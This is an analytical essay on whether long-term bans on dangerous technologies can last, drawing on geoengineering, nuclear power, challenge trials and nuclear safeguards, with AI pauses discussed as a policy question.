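# Long-term restrictions on technology: whether advance can be halted and whether monitoring can keep pace with destructive power

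## What a lasting restriction on technology is and how it can fail

A long-term restriction on technology is a rule meant to keep people from developing or using a dangerous technology for decades, for centuries or permanently. Examples include the treaty against biological weapons and the many national laws against human cloning. Most such rules address one particular harm, but since about 2000 a more general worry has grown that researchers may someday discover something too destructive for any society to adapt to. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued for relinquishment, which means giving up a line of technology altogether instead of regulating its use. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gave the worry its best-known form, the hypothesis that past some level of technology, devastation becomes the default outcome unless policing and global governance grow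 far stronger than they are.

A lasting restriction can fail because the rule stays the same while the technology gets cheaper. Suppose a forbidden weapon costs a billion dollars to build today, and the price halves every five years. In fifty years the weapon costs about a million dollars, and in a hundred years less than a thousand. Inspectors who at first watched a handful of governments would have to watch companies and universities too, and eventually almost everyone. A restraint regime consists of the rules, enforcement and monitoring that have to cope with this change. Monitoring means watching people, materials or machines for signs of forbidden activity.

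### Delay, bans and the end of invention

People who argue about restricting technology often mean different things by it. A government can delay a technology, ban its use, ban its development or, in theory, try to stop all invention.

The economic case for delay depends on what people learn in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, separate learning by doing, where scaling a technology up reveals its effects, from learning by waiting, where side effects emerge with time alone. Scaling up risks an irreversible mistake, while waiting forgoes benefits. In their model, a firm cares less than society about the harm, or gains more from success, and may know things the regulator does not. The regulator sets a hard cap at the pace it would choose on its own information, and revises the cap as evidence comes in. The cap restrains firms that would like to go faster,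 while those that go slower do so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, which also benefits society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case, and that among rules with this worst case, only this one would never give the regulator reason to replace it later. That stability would be valuable in a lasting restriction. But the model assumes perfect enforcement, by putting an infinite penalty on breaking the cap, and this is the assumption most in doubt over a century.

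A ban on using a technology still lets people develop it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids its parties to use weapons designed to blind people, and Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* (2024) that developers have since produced weapons that dazzle people or blind equipment instead. Breaking a ban on use usually means doing the harm itself, so monitors detect the violation only afterwards. With a ban on development, they can detect violations earlier, but they have to look inside laboratories and workshops. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) defines restraint broadly enough to cover both bans, as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it.

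Almost nobody defends stopping invention in general. Bostrom thinks this would require nearly all inventive activity everywhere to end, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Restrictions on particular technologies are easier to defend. Bostrom's example is laser enrichment of uranium, which could let a state make bomb material with less energy and in a smaller plant. Its benefit, slightly cheaper nuclear power, would hardly make up for that risk.

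### Whether every technology arrives in the end

Much of the doubt about restraint rests on a belief that somebody will eventually build every useful technology. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a careful version of this belief, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research and development effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The reasoning is that neglected routes get easier as instruments and general understanding improve for other reasons, until even a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture could be false if some capability stays too hard forever, or if people could develop one but never do, even while other research continues. A successful permanent ban on development would be an example of the second case. A ban on use could last even if the conjecture is true, because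 people can have a capability without using it.

Most of the evidence concerns multiple discovery. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) lists this among several such coincidences. Kevin Kelly adds in *Progression of the Inevitable* that separate continents arrived at technologies in a similar order, but concedes that nobody can prove the point without a time machine.

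Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test it at scale. They took 12,564 highly cited papers from 1900 to 2020 that had displaced the main work they built on, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper instead of the old one. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as versions of one breakthrough. For instance, Watson and Crick's double helix and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's work of the same year both displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken triple helix. On this measure, breakthroughs come in clusters, some of them large.

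That is good evidence that the loss of any one scientist matters little. It is much weaker evidence about bans, because the clusters formed in fields where researchers were mostly free to publish and compete for credit. Also, two papers that displace the same predecessor do not always report the same discovery. Li and colleagues hold that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen, and a regime would target those conditions.

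Sandberg makes a separate, non-historical argument based on the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one actor can take a step that affects everyone. If a hundred laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful project as worthwhile, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 63 per cent, even though all of them mean well. The remedy is to make them share information and decide together, which gets harder as their number grows.

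Barnett and colleagues also have to explain the bans that held. They run a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a stake in whether technology can be restricted. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job. Human cloning, they say, would take decades or longer to give any country an edge, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. That leaves a narrower claim, that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages.

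Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that this is unfalsifiable, since anything people leave unbuilt can be called not decisive enough. His best example is the wheel, which Mesoamericans put on children's toys but never on carts. Maas suspects that the historical record also makes restraint look rarer than it is, because weapons that governments shelve get less attention than those they build. Jan Kulveit objects that determinists treat humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. These objections don't refute the narrow claim, which is the serious one, but they show that it rests on few cases. Its answer to the cloning example is that not enough time has passed, which no evidence could yet disprove.

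### Changing the order

A weaker position has more support. Matt Clancy concludes in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that policy can probably greatly change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms tend to appear eventually in some form. If so, it makes sense to slow dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. Bostrom proposed this in *Existential Risks* (2002) and called it differential technological development.

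The order of inventions can matter enormously. Sandberg observes that nothing obvious forced vaccines to come after long sea voyages, and that if they had come first, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that followed European contact. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) gives low-emission energy as an example of deliberately influencing that order. Years of support sustained solar power while it could not compete, and the price of a panel fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total volume shipped. The unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage for protective technologies, because each needs only one willing funder.

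It is hard to pick the right technologies to restrict. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar and allowed its publication in the open literature, where American engineers found it and used it for the stealth bomber. Bostrom also acknowledges that changing the order in which technologies are developed cannot solve cases where protection stays much harder than destruction even once both technologies are mature, because the defence's head start runs out. In those cases, a restriction would have to last.

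### How a regime fails

Some violations go undetected. This is the most likely way for bans on what Sandberg calls "lightweight" technologies to fail, because people can develop them in small, inexpensive facilities that inspectors have no reason to visit. A ban can make the problem worse. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey about computer systems that might have experiences, includes among the objections to a moratorium that it could push the work underground, where safety standards are lower.

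Detection can also come too late to stop a breakout (a dash from permitted activity to a forbidden capability). Stopping one depends on the response window, the time between detecting the breakout and its success. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that pause AI development while their stock of computing power keeps growing. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader's paused position; two years in, it would need 5.74. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating is worth its cost only while catching up would take more than 6.89 months. That condition fails after 18.9 months, even though nobody has cheated and the gap between the two countries has not changed. The dates depend on assumed costs and payoffs, and halving the cost of monitoring delays the failure to month 31.8. The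 same problem can arise under other restrictions if some input to the forbidden work keeps growing while the rule stands.

A restriction can also fail because other states detect a violation but don't punish it. Enforcement can require as much sacrifice as a war, and the states capable of it may decide against it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that countries must be ready to use force in the extreme case where another country insists on pursuing a technology that could soon let a lone psychopath destroy the biosphere. He also expected democracies to find this very hard before any visible demonstration of the danger, though such a demonstration might itself end humanity.

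A party may leave the agreement. The remaining members then face a rival that is free to advance, so staying in puts them at a greater disadvantage, and one withdrawal can lead to others.

Political support can also fade even if nobody breaks the restriction. When a restriction works, no disaster occurs, and after two generations voters may notice only what they are going without. Sometimes support is uneven from the start. After Congress barred federal money in 1996 for research that destroys human embryos, American states provided their own funding to keep scientists from moving abroad.

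Finally, technical progress can make a rule ineffective while it remains in force. Chemists alter a banned drug until the law no longer covers it. The United States held back private work on encryption until 1996 by classing it as a munition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites this as a precedent for controlling research, while Barnett and colleagues cite the same controls as a failure. Both readings fit, because the controls worked for a time but stopped working once software began to cross borders over the internet.

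The damage done when a restriction collapses depends partly on what has built up while it was in force. *Futures with Digital Minds* includes the objection that computing power and know-how accumulate quietly during a moratorium, so when it ends, unprepared institutions face them all at once. A ban that fails after forty years could therefore leave people worse off than if there had been no ban.

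### Why duration matters

Over long periods, a small yearly risk of collapse becomes a near-certainty. If a regime that is still standing has a chance *p* of collapsing in any given year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving a thousand years is about one in 23,000. A regime would need a yearly risk of roughly one in 9,500 to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that a human institution was that safe.

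The yearly risk that a restriction fails may not stay constant, though, and its chance of lasting depends heavily on whether that risk rises or falls. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and grows by a fiftieth of its value each year, because the forbidden technology gets cheaper faster than monitoring improves, the chance of lasting a century drops to about 4 per cent. If the risk instead shrinks by a fiftieth each year, the chance of lasting forever is about 61 per cent. Permanent restraint is therefore conceivable, but it requires the yearly risk to keep falling fast enough indefinitely.

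What counts as a collapse also matters. *Existential Risks* allows that imperfect enforcement may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because some illegal production does limited harm and the regime can recover. With machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be terminal, so the sum applies in full.

The odds that a restriction on a particular technology will last depend on what the regime must monitor, since a uranium plant is easier to find than a computer file. Sandberg reviewed a long list of past bans, found none of them watertight, and concluded that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one body decides and enforces. The odds also depend on how fast monitoring must improve, which is set by how quickly falling costs and spreading skill increase the number of people who can break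 the rule. Finally, they depend on who holds the power to enforce the restriction, whether that power is strong enough to stop a violator, whether its holders will still be willing to use it in a hundred years, and what else they might do with it.

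## Valuable technologies that were held back

The useful evidence about restraint comes from cases where people stood to gain a great deal from a technology and still held back, since most unbuilt technologies are ones nobody much wanted. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, provided that people held back because of a harm that would not fall directly on them. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger examined geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials in the series *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

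### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the planet's environment to counter climate change. The most discussed method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would put reflective particles high in the atmosphere to send some sunlight back into space. Heninger estimates that it would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No single party could collect more than a small part of those benefits. A large country might see a net gain of about $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less, and an oil company that took on the project would risk a backlash in its markets.

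Until 2006 a taboo kept almost all scientists from publishing on geoengineering, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 appeared a year. Outdoor experiments remained very hard to carry out. Most climate scientists opposed them, and government funders listen to those scientists. Environmental groups, sometimes working with indigenous organisations, lobbied against individual projects. Heninger thinks large countries won't deploy the technology without field data on its risks, so blocking the experiments was enough to block deployment.

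SRM360, an information service on sunlight reflection, lists three cancelled experiments in its review *Outdoor SRM Experiments*. Activists campaigned against a British test in 2012, but it ended because two of the researchers turned out to hold a related patent. Sweden's government cancelled a Harvard balloon experiment in 2021, perhaps partly because the Saami Council objected. The city council of Alameda, California, stopped a sea-salt spraying study in 2024. Meanwhile, one small team released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide from a balloon, and since 2023 the company Make Sunsets has flown similar balloons and sold "cooling credits" to consumers. The restraint worked much better on universities, which depend on grants and reputation, than on people who don't.

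No central authority imposed these restraints. SRM360 finds no international law against researching or deploying geoengineering, although a United Nations biodiversity meeting adopted a moratorium on experiments in 2010, according to an opponent of the technology writing in Common Dreams (2010).

The taboo is now weakening. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £56.8 million on *Exploring Climate Cooling*, a programme that includes five outdoor experiments. The first began in January 2026 and pumps seawater onto Arctic ice in Canada to thicken it. The only stratospheric experiment will expose milligrams of mineral dust inside a container and release nothing. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). In October 2026,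 more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) contrasts the summit with the hundreds of researchers who had called for an end to public funding a few years earlier. Some mainstream environmental groups now openly ask for more research (Hiar, 2026, *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*).

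More than 30 American states have considered banning geoengineering, and nobody has yet deployed it at scale. But the restraint depended on scientists' disapproval, so a change in their opinion matters more than the tiny quantities used in the new experiments. If a large country goes ahead in the 2030s, geoengineering will be an example of a technology that was only delayed.

### Nuclear power

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that reactors would supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000, which was lower than its earlier forecasts. Their actual share has stayed at about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. When Heninger wrote in 2023, only two American reactors begun after 1978 had been completed, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and they were just starting up.

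Opposition to nuclear power began with local protests, such as the one that stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and grew into national organisations. These never won a national ban, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger is unsure whether activists intended this or whether the regulator had no stake in getting plants built.

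AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. High costs then led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned more slowly how to build them cheaply, which kept costs high. Regulators who meant only to control the use of reactors thus also slowed their development.

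Utilities had a reason to build nuclear plants, though much of the benefit would have gone to the public as cleaner air. Heninger estimates what Americans gave up by supposing that nuclear power replaces coal for a fifth of their electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. If nuclear power cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal, the switch would save $16 billion a year. It would also prevent about 20,000 premature deaths a year, because coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour and nuclear power 0.03. Replacing natural gas instead would save little money and about 2,000 lives a year. The financial estimate is weaker because it assumes that, under other rules, American construction costs could fall close to South Korea's, which are a quarter as high.

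Germany and Italy gave up nuclear power through open political decisions. Italian voters turned against it in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and 94 per cent rejected a revival in 2011. Angela Merkel's government decided to phase out nuclear power in Germany after the Fukushima accident. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, while the reduction in waste and accident risk was worth $0.2 billion. France kept its reactors and gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from them. Germany and Italy could make a different choice because the reactors gave France no decisive advantage over its neighbours. This fits the narrower claim of Barnett and colleagues that bans fail only against technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages.

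Demand from AI data centres is now testing the American restriction on nuclear power. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) reports that AI companies want five to fifty gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028. The upper figure is about half the capacity of all existing American reactors. Constellation Energy plans to reopen the Three Mile Island plant and sell all its electricity to Microsoft, according to C3 News Mag. The AI Now Institute argues in *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* that officials are using a supposed AI race with China to justify dropping safety thresholds that date from the Cold War. The revival may disappoint, because new plants still tend to run late and over budget, as even an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner that praises the technology concedes. Ordinary regulation still held the industry far below its forecasts for more than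 forty years, but the new demand suggests that the restriction lasted partly because no one with enough money strongly wanted it removed.

### Human challenge trials

A human challenge trial can test a vaccine in about two months, with fewer people than a standard trial, because researchers deliberately expose volunteers to the disease. In a standard trial, they give thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in challenge trials. Pfizer and Moderna also had reason to want faster results, since each earned tens of billions of dollars from its vaccine. Yet the first COVID-19 challenge trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in standard trials.

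The delay came from institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve research on people. Congress created the American system in 1974 after a series of scandals, including the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis. Heninger argues that the boards are cautious because they can expect infamy if someone dies in a trial they approved, but little credit for helping to speed up a vaccine. Researchers also cannot appeal a board's decision. The boards slowed challenge trials but did not end them, and researchers ran at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018.

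Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines two months sooner, which would have saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and roughly 100,000 lives. Another method he used, comparing deaths before and after the vaccines arrived, puts the number of lives saved at about 20,000.

Even the two-month saving is doubtful, because the estimate assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, while Heninger also reports that preparation takes at least eight months. If they had started in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, they would have been ready in September and finished the trial in November, the same month Pfizer published its results. Challenge trials would have saved much time only if laboratories had prepared before the pandemic or skipped steps, for example by exposing volunteers directly to sick people. Genetic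 Literacy Project's *Human challenge trials* (2020), written by an objector, adds that with nearly 100,000 newly confirmed cases a day, ordinary trials would find enough infections anyway. The case is therefore good evidence that ethics boards can slow a method for decades, but it does little to show that they resisted an incentive worth trillions.

### Why so little monitoring was needed

Monitoring cost almost nothing in these three cases, because breaking the rules in secret was either unprofitable or hard to do. A drug company could not have used a secret challenge trial to win approval for its vaccine. A utility cannot sell electricity from a hidden reactor. A country could hardly conceal a fleet of aircraft that sprayed the stratosphere every year.

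The number of possible violators also grew slowly. Heninger points out that aircraft prices are not falling as quickly as computer prices, and Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate. Regulators therefore never had to keep pace with a rapid spread of the capacity to do harm. Weapons are harder to restrict because a state can gain from having them before anyone else knows it has them.

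### A longer list

Maas lists about 160 candidate cases of technologies being delayed, restrained or abandoned, but says many still need much more analysis. The causes vary widely. English investors did not build mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for 250 years. A Soviet committee cancelled a planned national computer network. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have arrived decades late because early funding and hardware went to a rival approach.

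In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas suggests that one country or institution could more easily hold back on its own when the technology needed long development, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or if the public disliked the idea. He thinks these conditions are weak or absent for AI.

Some technologies did not advance as a forecaster would reasonably have expected. Between 1945 and 1961, the largest nuclear explosion grew roughly two-thousandfold, from about 25 kilotons to about 50 megatons. The physicist Edward Teller had plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, two hundred times larger again, but nobody built it, and the 1961 test is still the record. Heninger thinks bans on testing probably helped prevent larger bombs. Restraint was only part of the reason, because military planners also lost interest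 in huge bombs as missiles became accurate enough to make them unnecessary.

American forces seeded clouds as a weapon during the Vietnam War. Public outrage and a treaty then ended military weather control, although rival powers might have been expected to adopt it. Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* describes how people who had thought of cloud seeding as a farming tool came to see it as harmful to civilians, which forced a change of policy. The change in public attitudes ended one use of cloud seeding, but the technology survives, along with the knowledge and equipment behind it.

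### How much the cases prove

AI Impacts searches for cases that look like restraint and then studies them, and Maas compiles a similar list. Neither collection can show how often restraint succeeds, because that would require counting failed attempts as well. Some apparent successes may also be undetected failures. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons but kept developing them, and for years an observer could have listed it as a country that had given them up.

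There is also a bias in the other direction. Maas suspects that people overlook shelved projects, and he adds that when they do look back at one, they tend to assume it never could have worked. It is unclear which bias is larger, so the number of cases on a list is weak evidence about the odds of holding back the next technology.

People can also mistake poor economics for restraint. Maas writes that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. A simpler explanation is that batteries stored too little energy. Their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020, and electric cars returned. The two explanations overlap, since short range contributed to the cars' image, but weak batteries alone could have caused the decline. Heninger made a similar mistake by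 listing atomic gardening, which uses radiation to produce new plant varieties, among technologies that people proposed but never developed. A reader of AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replied that most Texas grapefruit and Californian rice come from such varieties, and that the method lost ground because it takes so much labour.

AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its three cases is who could have captured the value. Cleaner air and a shorter pandemic are worth a great deal to society, but a utility or a drug company can't charge for most of that. The incentive anyone actually faced may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. That is still a lot of money to forgo, but much less than a government might expect to gain from a technology that seemed likely to decide a war.

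Most of the restrictions described here were short. Heninger says the historical evidence is mostly for global pauses of about 50 years. If a restriction has a 50% chance of lasting 50 years and its yearly risk of collapse stays constant, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in a million. The Tokugawa restrictions lasted much longer than 50 years, but Japan had a single government that kept most foreigners out, and it rearmed quickly once Western warships arrived in the 1850s.

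### Heninger's case for muddling along

Some opponents of a long halt to AI think it would end in disaster or tyranny. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of death or severe decline within a century at more than 50 per cent if nobody builds advanced AI. Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose argue that an indefinite halt would need something like a worldwide police state, because research would otherwise move to permissive countries, and better methods would eventually make the technology possible on a personal computer.

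No reactor begun in the United States from 1978 on was running until 2023. This happened because one agency kept adding rules, even as the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger suggests that someone who learned of this gap in advance, in 1978, might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a world government.

He argues that national rules can have a global effect because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. These clusters depend on skilled people, capital, reliable law and the prospect of profit, so when regulation destroys one, it usually does not reappear elsewhere. Countries that flout international norms attract few innovators. The rest of the world mostly copies the leading countries, and will have nothing new to copy if they stop inventing. Nuclear power fits this pattern. China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows a design that ran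 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969, and its pebble-bed reactor is based on a German one that started up in 1967.

Heninger also doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation. Any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping, and he thinks the Soviet Union fell because even its elite stopped believing in it. Barnett grants that gradually tightening rules might hold AI back for 50 years, but thinks holding it back for a thousand would take something more drastic. Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium that all prohibitions only postpone a technology, since one banned in one place thrives in another.

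The strongest reply to Heninger draws on his own point that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation. American rules may have frozen reactor design, but they did not stop China and India from each starting ten or more new reactors of existing types. Once a working design exists, a regime has to watch everyone able to copy it, so rules in a few innovative countries are no longer enough. His argument therefore applies best to technologies nobody has made yet, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and much less well to nuclear weapons.

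The advantage can shrink even before anyone builds the forbidden technology. Permitted research solves parts of the problem, and average laboratories become able to do work that once required a leading one. Heninger expects progress in AI methods to slow dramatically during a long halt, because money and talent would go elsewhere. That is plausible if the halt covers most of the field, but if it covers only the most powerful systems, a large and profitable industry would keep improving the methods, chips and skills needed to build them.

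AI Impacts raises the further difficulty that some restrictions can tolerate less failure than others. Someone who worries about nuclear waste will probably think two plants are about twice as bad as one, so rules that prevent most construction prevent most of the harm. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, rules as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

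## Nuclear weapons and the factories they need

Nuclear weapons are a favourable case for monitoring, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either has always taken a large industrial effort. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and an enrichment plant has to separate it from almost identical atoms. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state must produce it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. The United States spent roughly $2 billion on its first bombs, and more than half of that went to the works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which mainly enriched uranium.

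The remaining steps are much easier to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares a ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb) with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors can check the production ban at a few large plants, where the work is slow. To check the ban on making weapons, they would have to search many military bases for work that is quick, takes little space and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Nuclear monitoring therefore concentrates on the material. If a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery, as in a thought experiment by Bostrom, inspectors would have no such plants to watch.

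### The plan for international ownership

The first proposal went further than inspection. In March 1946 a group led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised their government that inspectors alone could not police national nuclear industries, since the same plants could serve peaceful and military ends. The group wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess its purpose.

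The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that violators must face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

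Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Baruch's timetable would have let the United States keep its monopoly while foreigners took over Soviet plants.

### Promises and inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, leaves the plants under national control. It recognises as nuclear states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection, and in return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but no inspector checks that they do. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

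The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections but can't punish violators. Its board of 35 countries can report them to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear states has the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. The treaty also lets a state build an enrichment plant as long as it declares the plant and accepts inspection, so a country can come close to building a bomb without breaking any rule.

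### Two clocks

Under IAEA safeguards, a state reports how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the records, and leave seals and cameras behind. They are looking for the loss of a "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for waste in manufacturing, so it is larger than a bomb needs. The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.

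The IAEA calls the time a state would need to turn stolen material into finished metal parts for a weapon the conversion time. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's rule is that the time inspectors might take to notice the material is missing should roughly match the conversion time. The agency's traditional goals follow from this rule.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
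|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | the same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | the same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Suppose a state removes 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in the form of highly enriched oxide, the day after an inspection, and needs three weeks to convert it into weapon parts. Inspectors who return after three months would find the loss about ten weeks after the parts are ready, and even monthly inspections would find it about a week too late. With low enriched uranium, the state would need at least three months and would have to enrich the material further in a plant that inspectors might also be watching.

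The real margin is probably better than this. The IAEA's conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly. Cameras and surprise visits can also reveal a theft between scheduled inspections. But detection must come well before conversion is complete, because other governments need time to confirm the finding, agree on a response and carry it out. A monthly check on bomb-ready metal leaves them almost no time to do this. The safest course is to keep states from accumulating such material at all, and limits on enrichment do more to prevent that than frequent inspections do.

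### Nine nuclear states

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2019 Bostrom counted nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. No terrorist group or other non-state actor is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon.

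This is a good record, though inspection explains only part of it. Many countries had allies who promised to defend them with nuclear weapons, and others saw little use for a bomb. South Africa secretly built six bombs outside the NPT, then dismantled them around 1990, without being forced to by inspectors, as its border war ended and apartheid neared its end. It joined the treaty in 1991. When the government revealed the programme in 1993, inspectors used the enrichment plant's records to reconstruct years of production and check that no uranium was missing. They could do this because the material had come from one plant and the government wanted them to believe its account.

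Inspectors did worse in Iraq. It belonged to the NPT, and they regularly visited its declared sites while it worked on a bomb in undeclared buildings. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq also hid the extent of this work from American intelligence and had come very close to a weapon before the 1991 Gulf War. Even after the war, it concealed parts of the programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

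Before the discovery, inspectors mostly checked whether a state's declaration was correct. The discovery led the IAEA to work from 1993 on ways to check whether it was also complete. In 1997 the agency's board adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had also brought a protocol into force. In 75 of those 137, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. The lack of a wider conclusion shows how much harder it is to rule out a hidden plant than to audit a known one, though it is not evidence of cheating.

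In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. North Korea threatened to leave the NPT, then froze its plutonium production in 1994 in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. That arrangement collapsed in 2002 amid American accusations of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Faster inspection would not have helped. Other governments had more than three years' warning from the withdrawal, and more than a decade's from the first discrepancy, but they did not use force, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and sanctions were not enough.

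### Iran from the 2015 deal to late 2026

Iran's 2015 deal with six powers was meant to slow any move from civilian enrichment to a bomb. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and stop using about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the spinning machines that do the enriching. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months. The main limits on enrichment were due to end after 10 to 15 years.

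The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent usual in weapons. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The day before the bombing began, Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit the next day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

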